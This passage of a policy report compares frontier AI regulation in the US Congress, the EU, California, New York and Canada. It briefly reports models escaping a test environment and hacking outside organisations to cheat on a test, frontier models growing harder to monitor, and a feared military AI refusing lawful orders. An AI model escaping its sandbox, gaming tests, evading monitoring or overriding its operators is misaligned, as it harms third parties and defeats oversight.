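| Legal basis | A ministerial decision; no power over companies | The same; ministers promising a statute | The same, now in the Cabinet Office; no frontier AI law |
| Money | Initial £100 million; conditional promise of yearly funding to 2030 | No spending-review settlement yet beyond March 2026 | £60 million a year to March 2030, plus £120 million over an unstated period |
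| People | Permanent chair; a small but fast-growing research team | Same chair; more than 30 technical staff at the May 2024 count | More than 100 technical staff at the January count; two new directors |
| Survival across a change of government | Untested | Seven months under Labour; new name, slightly narrower remit | Still testing and publishing after a new prime minister abolished its ministry |
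| Legislative activity | No AI bill in the King's Speech | Bill promised and already delayed | Two committee reports calling for new law; no frontier AI bill introduced |

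## Hearings, witnesses and bills in the US Congress

Members of the US Congress introduced 392 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024, and committees questioned 131 witnesses at AI hearings in 2023 alone. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law regulating the developers of frontier models. Counts of hearings and bills are the easiest of the five indicators to collect and the most often quoted, but they are easy to misread because most cover AI in general and small changes in definition change the totals substantially.

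### Witnesses at AI hearings

The best-known count of witnesses comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It found 5 witnesses at AI hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. It gives no figure for 2024, but according to a chart description on the survey's web page, *Policy and Governance* (2026), the number fell that year before rising to 102, so it was below 102 in 2024. The count for 2026 should appear in next year's edition.

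The survey's headline is that the number of witnesses has grown twentyfold since 2017. The arithmetic is right, but the starting point is five people, and the headline hides a fall of 22 percent between 2023 and 2025. Measured from 2022, the number grew almost sixfold. To judge whether the surge of 2023 lasted, it's more useful to ask how much of it remained two years later:

(102 − 18) ÷ (131 − 18) = 84 ÷ 113 ≈ 74 percent.

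Congress kept about three-quarters of the increase. Peters and Hogwood found a similar pattern in federal organisations, where activity fell after a peak but not to its old level. The dip in 2024 may mean little, because Congress usually holds fewer hearings in an election year. The 2026 figure could be low for the same reason.

Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 percent in 2025, while government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent and academia's from 26 to 15. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although a mixed "other" category, which includes nonprofits and civil society, is slightly larger at 38 percent.

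The 2017–18 shares are based on very few witnesses. The smallest total that fits all four percentages is 23, which would include 3 from industry and 8 from government. The 2025 shares imply about 38 witnesses from industry and 10 from government. If these numbers are right, officials testified roughly twice as often per year in 2025 as in 2017–18, and their share fell only because the number of witnesses from other groups grew faster.

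The growth in industry witnesses is still some evidence of the kind of attention AI gets. Officials mostly testify about programmes they run, while companies testify about technology they sell and rules they could accept. With nearly four company witnesses for every official, Congress is probably spending more time on how to treat the industry than on overseeing what the government already does. Stanford HAI gives a more benign explanation, which is that private companies build most frontier models and so have much of the relevant expertise. The witness shares can't distinguish between these explanations, because they are based on who employed the witnesses, not what they argued.

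### What the hearings were about

Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses from 2017 to 2025 into twelve subjects, none of which is frontier safety. Of about 425 witnesses, 113 testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence. A hearing on dangerous capabilities could fall under either subject, or under "user risks, rights, and protections". The series therefore measures interest in AI as a whole and cannot show whether interest in frontier models rose or fell after 2023.

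A witness count also ignores which side each witness was on. Congressional committees held four AI hearings in one week of September 2025, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *AI Hearings* (2025). At one, a House Judiciary subcommittee debated preemption, in which federal law would override state AI laws. Three witnesses invited by Republicans argued for preemption, and one listed state rules on frontier models among those it could override. All three would add to the count just as witnesses who asked for such rules would.

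Other hearings had little to do with safety. On 14 January 2026, House committees held two AI hearings, one about students and workers and the other about the White House's AI Action Plan. *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026), from FABBS, an association of behavioural science societies, describes both.

Some of the most relevant discussions were not hearings. In *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, Lenhart (2024), a former congressional staff member who tracks AI bills, recalls that in 2023 the Senate majority leader thought generative AI so new that it needed a more "innovative" process than public hearings, which a count of public hearings would leave out. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held an informal roundtable on AI's potential. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes how the talk turned to existential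 fears as members aired their worries, including that a military AI system might refuse, for moral reasons, to let American forces use lethal force. A roundtable like this may be better evidence of real concern than a hearing, since members had less of an audience to perform for, but it would add no witnesses to the series.

### Bills introduced and bills enacted

A bill can pass at any point in the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so a conversion rate (the share of proposed bills that pass) should cover both years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 171 AI bills proposed in 2023 and 221 in 2024, or 392 for the 118th Congress, and four that passed in 2024. Dividing the four by the 221 proposed that year gives 1.8 percent, but some of the four may have been proposed in 2023. Dividing by 392 gives 1.0 percent, and the rate would be slightly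 higher if any AI bills passed in 2023.

No comparable total exists for the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, because Stanford dropped its count of proposed federal bills from the 2026 edition. By September 2026, members had introduced "dozens" of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and does not address frontier safety.

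The table compares this with a much narrower definition, which covers only bills that would set up government testing of frontier models or put duties on their developers.

| | 118th Congress (2023–24) | 119th Congress (to early December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of AI: introduced | 392 | No complete count |
| Any mention of AI: enacted | At least 4 | At least 1 |
| Conversion rate | About 1%, or slightly more | Cannot be calculated |
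| Frontier safety: introduced | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Frontier safety: enacted as separate laws | 0 | 0 |
| Conversion rate | 0% | 0% |

The zero pass rates for frontier AI bills provide almost no information about how much Congress cares about frontier AI. If each of four such bills had the same 1 percent chance of passing as AI bills in general, all four would fail 96 percent of the time (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). A Congress that cared a great deal about the issue could therefore easily have the same record as one that didn't care at all. With so few bills, the rate would be informative only if at least one passed.

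The rate for all AI bills has a different problem because it combines bills on very different subjects. Lenhart's examples from 2023 include bills on using AI against algal blooms, on rail safety, on border security and on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons. She found no proposal to require approval before an AI system went on the market, although other countries were considering that. Most of the growth in AI bills in 2023 therefore probably did not come from bills about frontier risk.

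### Why some sources find no AI law and others find 25

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition counts 25 AI laws passed by Congress between 2016 and 2025, and the same chapter describes comprehensive federal AI legislation as absent. Both are correct, because counts of AI laws include those that deal with one use of AI, fund research, or mention AI in passing. People who say that Congress has passed no AI law usually mean a general law on AI developers or their products.

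It can be unclear which bills count as AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same news site reported that day that the House had passed a bill on what utilities charge data centres for new power. Someone who counts data-centre policy as AI policy would say that the House had passed an AI bill.

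The lists also follow different rules for what to include. For the 118th Congress, Mintz tried to limit *AI Legislation* to bills that mainly concern AI regulation or would create significant AI policies. Steptoe warns that its tracker covers selected topics. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a tally of 22 AI bills introduced by mid-June, apparently in 2025, which is about a fifth of the pace Stanford found for 2024. The lower count is much more likely to reflect a stricter definition than a collapse in interest.

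### Omnibus laws, keywords and changes of method

Congress often passes small proposals inside a very large bill, known as an omnibus. Stanford's 2025 edition warns that it counts each omnibus once, and gives the yearly defence authorisation act as its example. The act for 2024 had at least three separate AI provisions, according to Lenhart:

- a competition to develop ways of detecting and watermarking AI-generated content
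- a council to oversee the ethical use of data and AI in the Defense Department
- an assessment of whether the department's AI complies with a testing framework

Counting these as three laws would raise the 118th Congress's conversion rate from 1.0 to as much as 1.8 percent. None of them regulates frontier developers, so the narrow rate would stay at zero.

Spending laws are a more serious omission. The US centre's appropriation for fiscal 2026 is probably the most important thing the 119th Congress has done for frontier testing, but it isn't on Steptoe's list of enacted AI laws, presumably because it was part of a general spending bill.

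Keyword searches produce the opposite error, counting hearings that are not about AI. One online tracker, *Hearings*, lists committee meetings if AI appears in the title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 it listed a hearing called "Court Packing: A Threat to the Supreme Court's Legitimacy" because the subcommittee that held it handles AI as well as the courts. The tracker includes an explanation of this rule and a warning that its coverage is partial.

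Changes of method make it risky to compare one edition of a survey with the next. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 181 proposed federal bills for 2023, which the following edition changed to 171. The totals for enacted laws moved more:

| AI laws passed | 2025 edition, covering 2016–24 | 2026 edition, covering 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
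| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

The second column covers an extra year, so its totals could be lower only if the method had changed. Stanford HAI had switched to another organisation's database, Digital Policy Alert, and warns in a footnote that the numbers may differ. The drop of fifteen in Russia's total reflects this switch, not repeals. Congress passed at least one AI law in 2025, so at least three of the 27 American laws must have dropped off the list. A trend is better measured using a whole series from one edition.

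Counts of regulations are the least reliable measure of concern about safety. Stanford found 25 AI-related federal regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, using documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Federal policy changed direction in 2025, though the count barely moved. The 58 include Trump's January order to remove barriers to AI, his December order against state AI laws, and Biden's AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department dropped in May. Stanford's 2025 edition describes the method as a search for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which would count both a safety rule and an order abolishing it.

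The kinds of document changed too. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most AI-related regulations, with 14. In 2025 the president's office issued 28, nearly half the total, and many of those were executive orders.

Stanford's method may soon undercount federal AI regulation, because agencies have been under orders since 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If Stanford keeps its old search term, regulation will seem to have dropped sharply in late 2026. Anyone using the method can avoid this by adding the new term to the search.

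### A stricter count for 2026

A better measure would count only bills that are specifically about frontier models, have been approved by a full committee, and provide funding. Committee approval takes a majority and some of the committee's limited time, and requiring funding would exclude more bills. Of the first eleven bills in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a think tank, seven carry the note "No direct appropriations". One of those seven would have the National Science Foundation award research grants but provides no money for them.

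This count is small enough to do by hand. The table gives it for the main frontier AI proposals in the second session of the 119th Congress, from January to early December 2026.

| Proposal | Approved by committee? | Money for frontier work | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, to put the US centre into law | Yes, in June | $20 million a year authorised | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Apparently, by September | None reported | No |
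| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | No | No amount for the centre | No |
| H.R. 8516 | No | $10 million authorised for the centre in fiscal 2027 | No |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Still a draft in June | Not applicable | No |

The result is one bill, compared with the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer and the dozens that members introduced. Even that bill would only authorise money, not appropriate it.

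The FRONTIER Act shows a weakness in the rule. The bipartisan House bill, from July 2026, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Saxena's summary of the bills that had cleared committee singles out a measure with audits, transparency and incident reporting for developers of advanced AI, which is very probably the same bill. The FRONTIER Act would bind companies much more than H.R. 9363, under which they would take part in testing voluntarily. But a bill that makes companies pay for audits may need little federal money, so the rule leaves out the stronger of the two. A better rule would count bills with either federal funding or an enforceable duty on developers, which would probably make the 2026 total two.

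Reasonable people will disagree about which bills are "frontier-specific". The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act comes, would have combined audits of developers with a three-year preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft could be counted as a step towards regulation or away from it. Publishing the list of bills along with the total would let readers reclassify bills and adjust the count.

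The stricter count can also overstate the chance that a law will pass. By autumn 2024, committees had approved bills on the US AI Safety Institute, but those bills did not become law. A high count is better evidence that a law is possible than that it is likely.

### The case for counting anyway

Hearings and bills are useful evidence because they are public and appear early. By contrast, staffing figures for the US centre are partly estimates, and some of the government's cyber testing is secret. At the end of 2023 the centre had no budget or director, but Congress was already visibly much more interested in AI. Published totals take longer. Stanford's figures for 2023 came out in April 2024, so an observer who wanted them sooner would have had to keep a list, as Lenhart had been doing since April 2023.

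Stanford's 2025 edition compared how often AI came up in legislative proceedings with the number of AI laws in selected countries, and found that countries with more discussion generally had more laws. This is the best statistical evidence for counting mentions, but it isn't strong. Both numbers cover 2016 to 2024, so the comparison can't show that the discussion came before the laws. Russia was one of the exceptions, with many more laws than its level of discussion would suggest, but the next edition cut its total by three-quarters. The laws also cover all kinds of AI, not only frontier AI.

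The most persuasive argument is that hearings and failed bills prepare later laws. Lenhart traces one example to 2019, when Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first bill to require watermarks on deepfakes, which didn't pass. By the end of 2023 there were six proposals for some kind of disclosure, and Congress had put the watermark competition into the defence act. Clarke's bill would count as a failure in a conversion rate, although part of its idea became law about four years later. The provision that passed was much weaker, however, because a competition to develop watermarks doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

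The effort to put the US centre into law may follow the same path. The 2024 bills failed, but H.R. 9363 revived their idea in 2026 and won a unanimous committee vote. Roll Call's report on the vote describes the bill as authorising funding for an existing centre, which is an easier request than creating one. Interest in wider rules had also grown by then. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027 or 2028, the 2023 hearings will look like useful preparation.

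### The indicators at the three dates

The surge in hearings and bills by the end of 2023 predicted later attention well but legislation poorly. Most of the increase in witnesses persisted in 2025, but Congress had enacted no frontier AI statute by December 2026. This fits the prediction, at least for the United States, that early counts would not show where binding laws would appear. The table marks totals that Stanford had not yet published at the end of 2023.

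| Indicator | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute on frontier models | The same | The same |
| Money | None appropriated for frontier testing | $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; one committee-approved bill would authorise $20 million a year |
| People | Not applicable; witnesses are not staff | Not applicable | Not applicable |
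| Survival across a change of government | Untested | Republicans in control of both chambers; all earlier bills lapsed | The idea of a statutory centre back, with unanimous committee support |
| Legislative activity | Sharp rise (later counts: 131 witnesses and 171 bills in 2023) | Fewer witnesses but more bills in 2024 than in 2023 (later counts) | 102 witnesses in 2025; one bill on the strict count for 2026, probably two if duties on developers also qualify |

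## Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a statute with penalties for frontier developers, which Congress has not done. No legislature has repealed any of the three, so all would count as durable if survival were the only measure, but they differ widely in practical effect. By December 2026, the EU was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic under its law. California's law had been in effect for eleven months but did not cover that year's best-known AI accident, and New York's had not yet taken effect.

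### The EU's duties on the most capable models

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can adjust this threshold without a new law, which gives the Act some protection against the policy drift that Galvin and Hacker describe.

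Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

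The duties and the penalties arrived in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Provisional deal on the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models released before August 2025 |

Almost 32 months passed between the deal and the first day on which a company could pay for breaking the frontier rules. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. (The 7 percent maximum that made news in 2023 applies to banned uses of AI.)

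### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

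The AI Office already had two serious incidents to ask about. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and requested more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting.

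In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), but it had not fined anyone under the frontier rules.

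Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times therefore thought it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach. The exemption may not apply to one of the two OpenAI models, the company's flagship, if it was already on sale when it was tested. But if the exemption does apply, the Act has a large gap, because developers can use their newest models internally for months before releasing them to the public.

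### A small team with large powers

Press reports give three sizes for the team doing this work. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July, ABC News reported an addition of 38 people to the AI Office, and the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. These are probably the same people, so adding the figures would overstate the team's size.

The AI Office has the power to demand access to a model, but it has fewer than half as many people as the UK's institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and lacks that power. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, and predicts that a team of 36 will mostly respond to complaints and won't check companies systematically.

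The office's funding is harder to trace than its staffing because the office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency with its own budget. The New York Times found that limits on funding and staff had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

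Another problem, raised by three civil society groups in an open letter in November, is that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to independently check providers' claims about computing power and test results. More staff would help only if they had the technical skill to run these checks.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology rules. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the rules they postponed were due to start.

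The omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It postponed rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Providers of systems already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-made content (Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026)). The omnibus made the Act stricter in one area, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

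The amendments to the EU AI Act left its frontier duties intact. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, found that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, and the frontier duties had applied since August 2025. This is stronger evidence of durability than if the duties had survived without review, because lawmakers were revising the Act and looking for ways to lighten it.

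One likely reason is that the high-risk rules affect many European businesses, while the frontier duties apply to only a handful of companies, most of them American. The July hacks can't be the reason, because Parliament had adopted the text a month earlier. If the number of European companies affected is the reason, the duties could become less secure as Europe's own frontier developers grow. In 2023, France lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly to help the French developer Mistral.

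### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

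California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, and California would need to prove at least 300 violations to match that maximum.

California's SB 53 is Senator Scott Wiener's second, weaker attempt at a frontier AI law. His SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models promptly and to have yearly outside audits. It passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. As expanded in July 2025, the bill included outside audits starting in 2030, but the final version did not. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments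 also narrowed which employees qualify as whistleblowers (Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

Within a year, the cuts had left the OpenAI hack outside SB 53's scope, and Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack was probably excluded because the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither.

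*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. It argues that early rules can lock in bad policies while late ones leave people exposed, and that a law like SB 53 produces the evidence for better rules later. It accepts that California still needs better capacity to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents. The argument depends on the state acting on what it learns, and early signs suggest it will. In 2026 California passed laws creating a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and a registry of AI auditors that starts in 2029, though neither law requires developers to have an audit. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend, by 16 November, policies on mandatory independent checks, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

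Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes. It has hired at least one frontier AI specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify*. Two other contributors to that report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that a state office has to compete with AI companies for such people.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million,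 and added an office to oversee the law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
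| Who seeks penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Known staff | At least one specialist | One full-time hire by September 2026; an attorney general's unit announced in November |

New York has done more than California to show who will enforce its law. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. By then the oversight office had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). One hire is a very small start, and announcing a unit doesn't show how many of its posts have been filled.

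States with few staff could do more by sharing what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use to exchange confidential information. Sharing would be more useful now that Illinois also has a frontier AI law with similar provisions on transparency and incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

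### Federal attempts to override the states

The most serious threat to the state laws has come from the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders looked for another way to block state enforcement that November (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but this also failed.

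Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed officials to list the laws they considered most burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only a federal statute, or a rule based on one, can preempt it, though a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. The task force therefore has to persuade judges, for example by arguing that a state is unlawfully regulating commerce beyond its borders. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order doesn't seem to have deterred many states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about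 a week later, and by June 2026 states had increased their regulation of AI (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

Congress, unlike the president, could override state AI laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

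The draft would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken frontier regulation overall. Its mandatory audits are more demanding than anything in either state law and would apply nationwide. However, Congress might keep the preemption but drop or weaken the audits before passing a final bill. The 2025 moratorium offered the states nothing in exchange, so a senator who voted against it could consistently support a bargain like this one.

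| Attempt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Dead since the Senate vote of July 2025 |
| Order of December 2025 | In effect; the task force counts California's laws among its targets, and SB 53 remains in operation |
| Three-year preemption | Not enacted; would need a fresh start in the new Congress in January 2027 |

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The next Congress therefore looks unlikely to preempt state laws without setting strong federal rules. A bargain remains possible, since one of the draft's two sponsors is a Democrat.

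### How a statute can lose force without repeal

The histories of these laws and Colorado's illustrate five ways to weaken a statute without repealing it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending and has little to do with frontier models, but it is included here because it has faced more setbacks than any other state AI law.

| Way | Example | Effect on frontier duties by December 2026 |
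|---|---|---|
| Delay | In August 2025 Colorado's legislature moved the start of its AI Act from February to June 2026 | None |
| Amendment | New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect | Lower fines and no ban on dangerous releases |
| Thin enforcement | The EU began enforcing its frontier rules with about 36 people | Slower and more selective enforcement |
| Preemption | The June 2026 draft would suspend state laws on AI development | None so far |
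| Litigation | Colorado's AI Act became the test case in the legal fight over state AI laws (Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*) | None so far |

Laws seem much more likely to change before they take effect than after, so a distant start date seems a good reason to trust a new statute less. Colorado's act, the RAISE Act and the EU's high-risk rules all changed between passage and the day they were due to start. The EU's frontier duties and SB 53 have not been cut since taking effect. Changing a law before it starts disrupts very little, because companies have not yet spent money on complying and no official has a job enforcing it. Five examples can't establish a rule, though, and the two laws that weren't cut have been in effect for less than a year and a half.

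Amendment is the hardest of the five indicators to interpret because it can strengthen or weaken a law. New York's rewrite did both by cutting the penalties and creating an office to apply them.

Thin enforcement is harder for outsiders to see than a delay or an amendment. Those need a public vote, but an enforcer can fall behind without anyone deciding that it should. The OpenAI hack showed a different problem, which is that SB 53 never covered that kind of incident.

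### In force, staffed, used

"Statute with penalties" is too broad a category to distinguish these laws. Three questions give a finer measure:

- **In force:** do the duties bind developers today, and can someone penalise a breach today?
- **Staffed:** has the enforcer filled technical posts for this work?
- **Used:** has the enforcer exercised a legal power over a particular company?

| Statute | In force | Staffed | Used |
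|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, frontier duties | Yes, with penalties since August 2026 | Partly, with 36 to 40 people | Yes; formal requests, but no fine |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Barely, on public evidence | Apparently not |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, until 1 January 2027 | Barely | No |

The EU's law is clearly ahead by this measure. In August 2025 it would have met only half of the first test, because its duties applied but nobody could yet enforce them. The state laws could catch up quickly in 2027 if New York staffs its two new units and California acts on Newsom's recommendations.

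The third question needs care because a law can work without any enforcement. If every developer published an honest framework and reported every incident, California's attorney general would have no violations to act on, and the law would look unused. The measure is therefore most informative after a serious incident, when a regulator that does nothing has to explain why. After the hacks of summer 2026, the AI Office used its powers within weeks, although it may yet find that the Act doesn't cover what happened.

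### The indicators at the three dates

At the end of 2023, the legal basis indicator predicted the EU's path well. The EU had a deal on a statute with penalties, which led to binding duties on frontier developers, and those duties survived a campaign to simplify the Act. None of the indicators would have identified California or New York, because neither state had a frontier law close to passing. In February 2025, legal basis overstated the EU's position, because the Act was in force but its frontier duties did not yet apply. Staffing has since become more informative, because it shows how much of the law a government can enforce.

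| Indicator | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Provisional deal on the EU Act; no state frontier law | EU Act in force, but not its frontier duties; SB 1047 vetoed | EU duties and penalties in force; SB 53 in force; RAISE Act due on 1 January 2027 |
| Money | None yet for enforcement | AI Office funded from within the Commission | The same; reports of budget constraints |
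| People | AI Office not yet set up | AI Office at work, without powers to fine model providers | 36 to 40 people on frontier safety in the EU; very few known in either state |
| Survival across a change of government | Untested | EU Act kept after the 2024 European elections, under the same Commission president | Frontier duties untouched by the omnibus; California's law faces a new governor in January 2027 |
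| Legislative activity | EU negotiations finished; no state bill near passage | SB 53 introduced as a much narrower bill | Illinois law passed; new audit laws in California; federal preemption proposed but not enacted |

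## Canada's lost bill and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Canada and South Korea each had AI legislation stuck in committee at the end of 2023, and each got a new leader in 2025. Canada's bill died in January 2025, and the government had not revived it by December 2026. South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the president, and the act took effect in January 2026. Both countries opened an AI safety institute in November 2024. The Basic Act gives South Korea's institute a legal basis, while Canada's institute rests on a budget decision.

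### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Bill C-27, which Justin Trudeau's government introduced in June 2022, was mainly a privacy bill. One of its three parts, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations. According to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, AIDA's inclusion surprised many people, and the government had done little to consult industry or civil society first.

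AIDA's original text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, since it came five months before ChatGPT. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have required developers to assess and reduce risks before releasing a general-purpose system, and to make its output identifiable as AI-made. The amendments had no separate tier for the most capable models, so AIDA would not have been a frontier law like the EU's, though it was the closest Canada has come to one.

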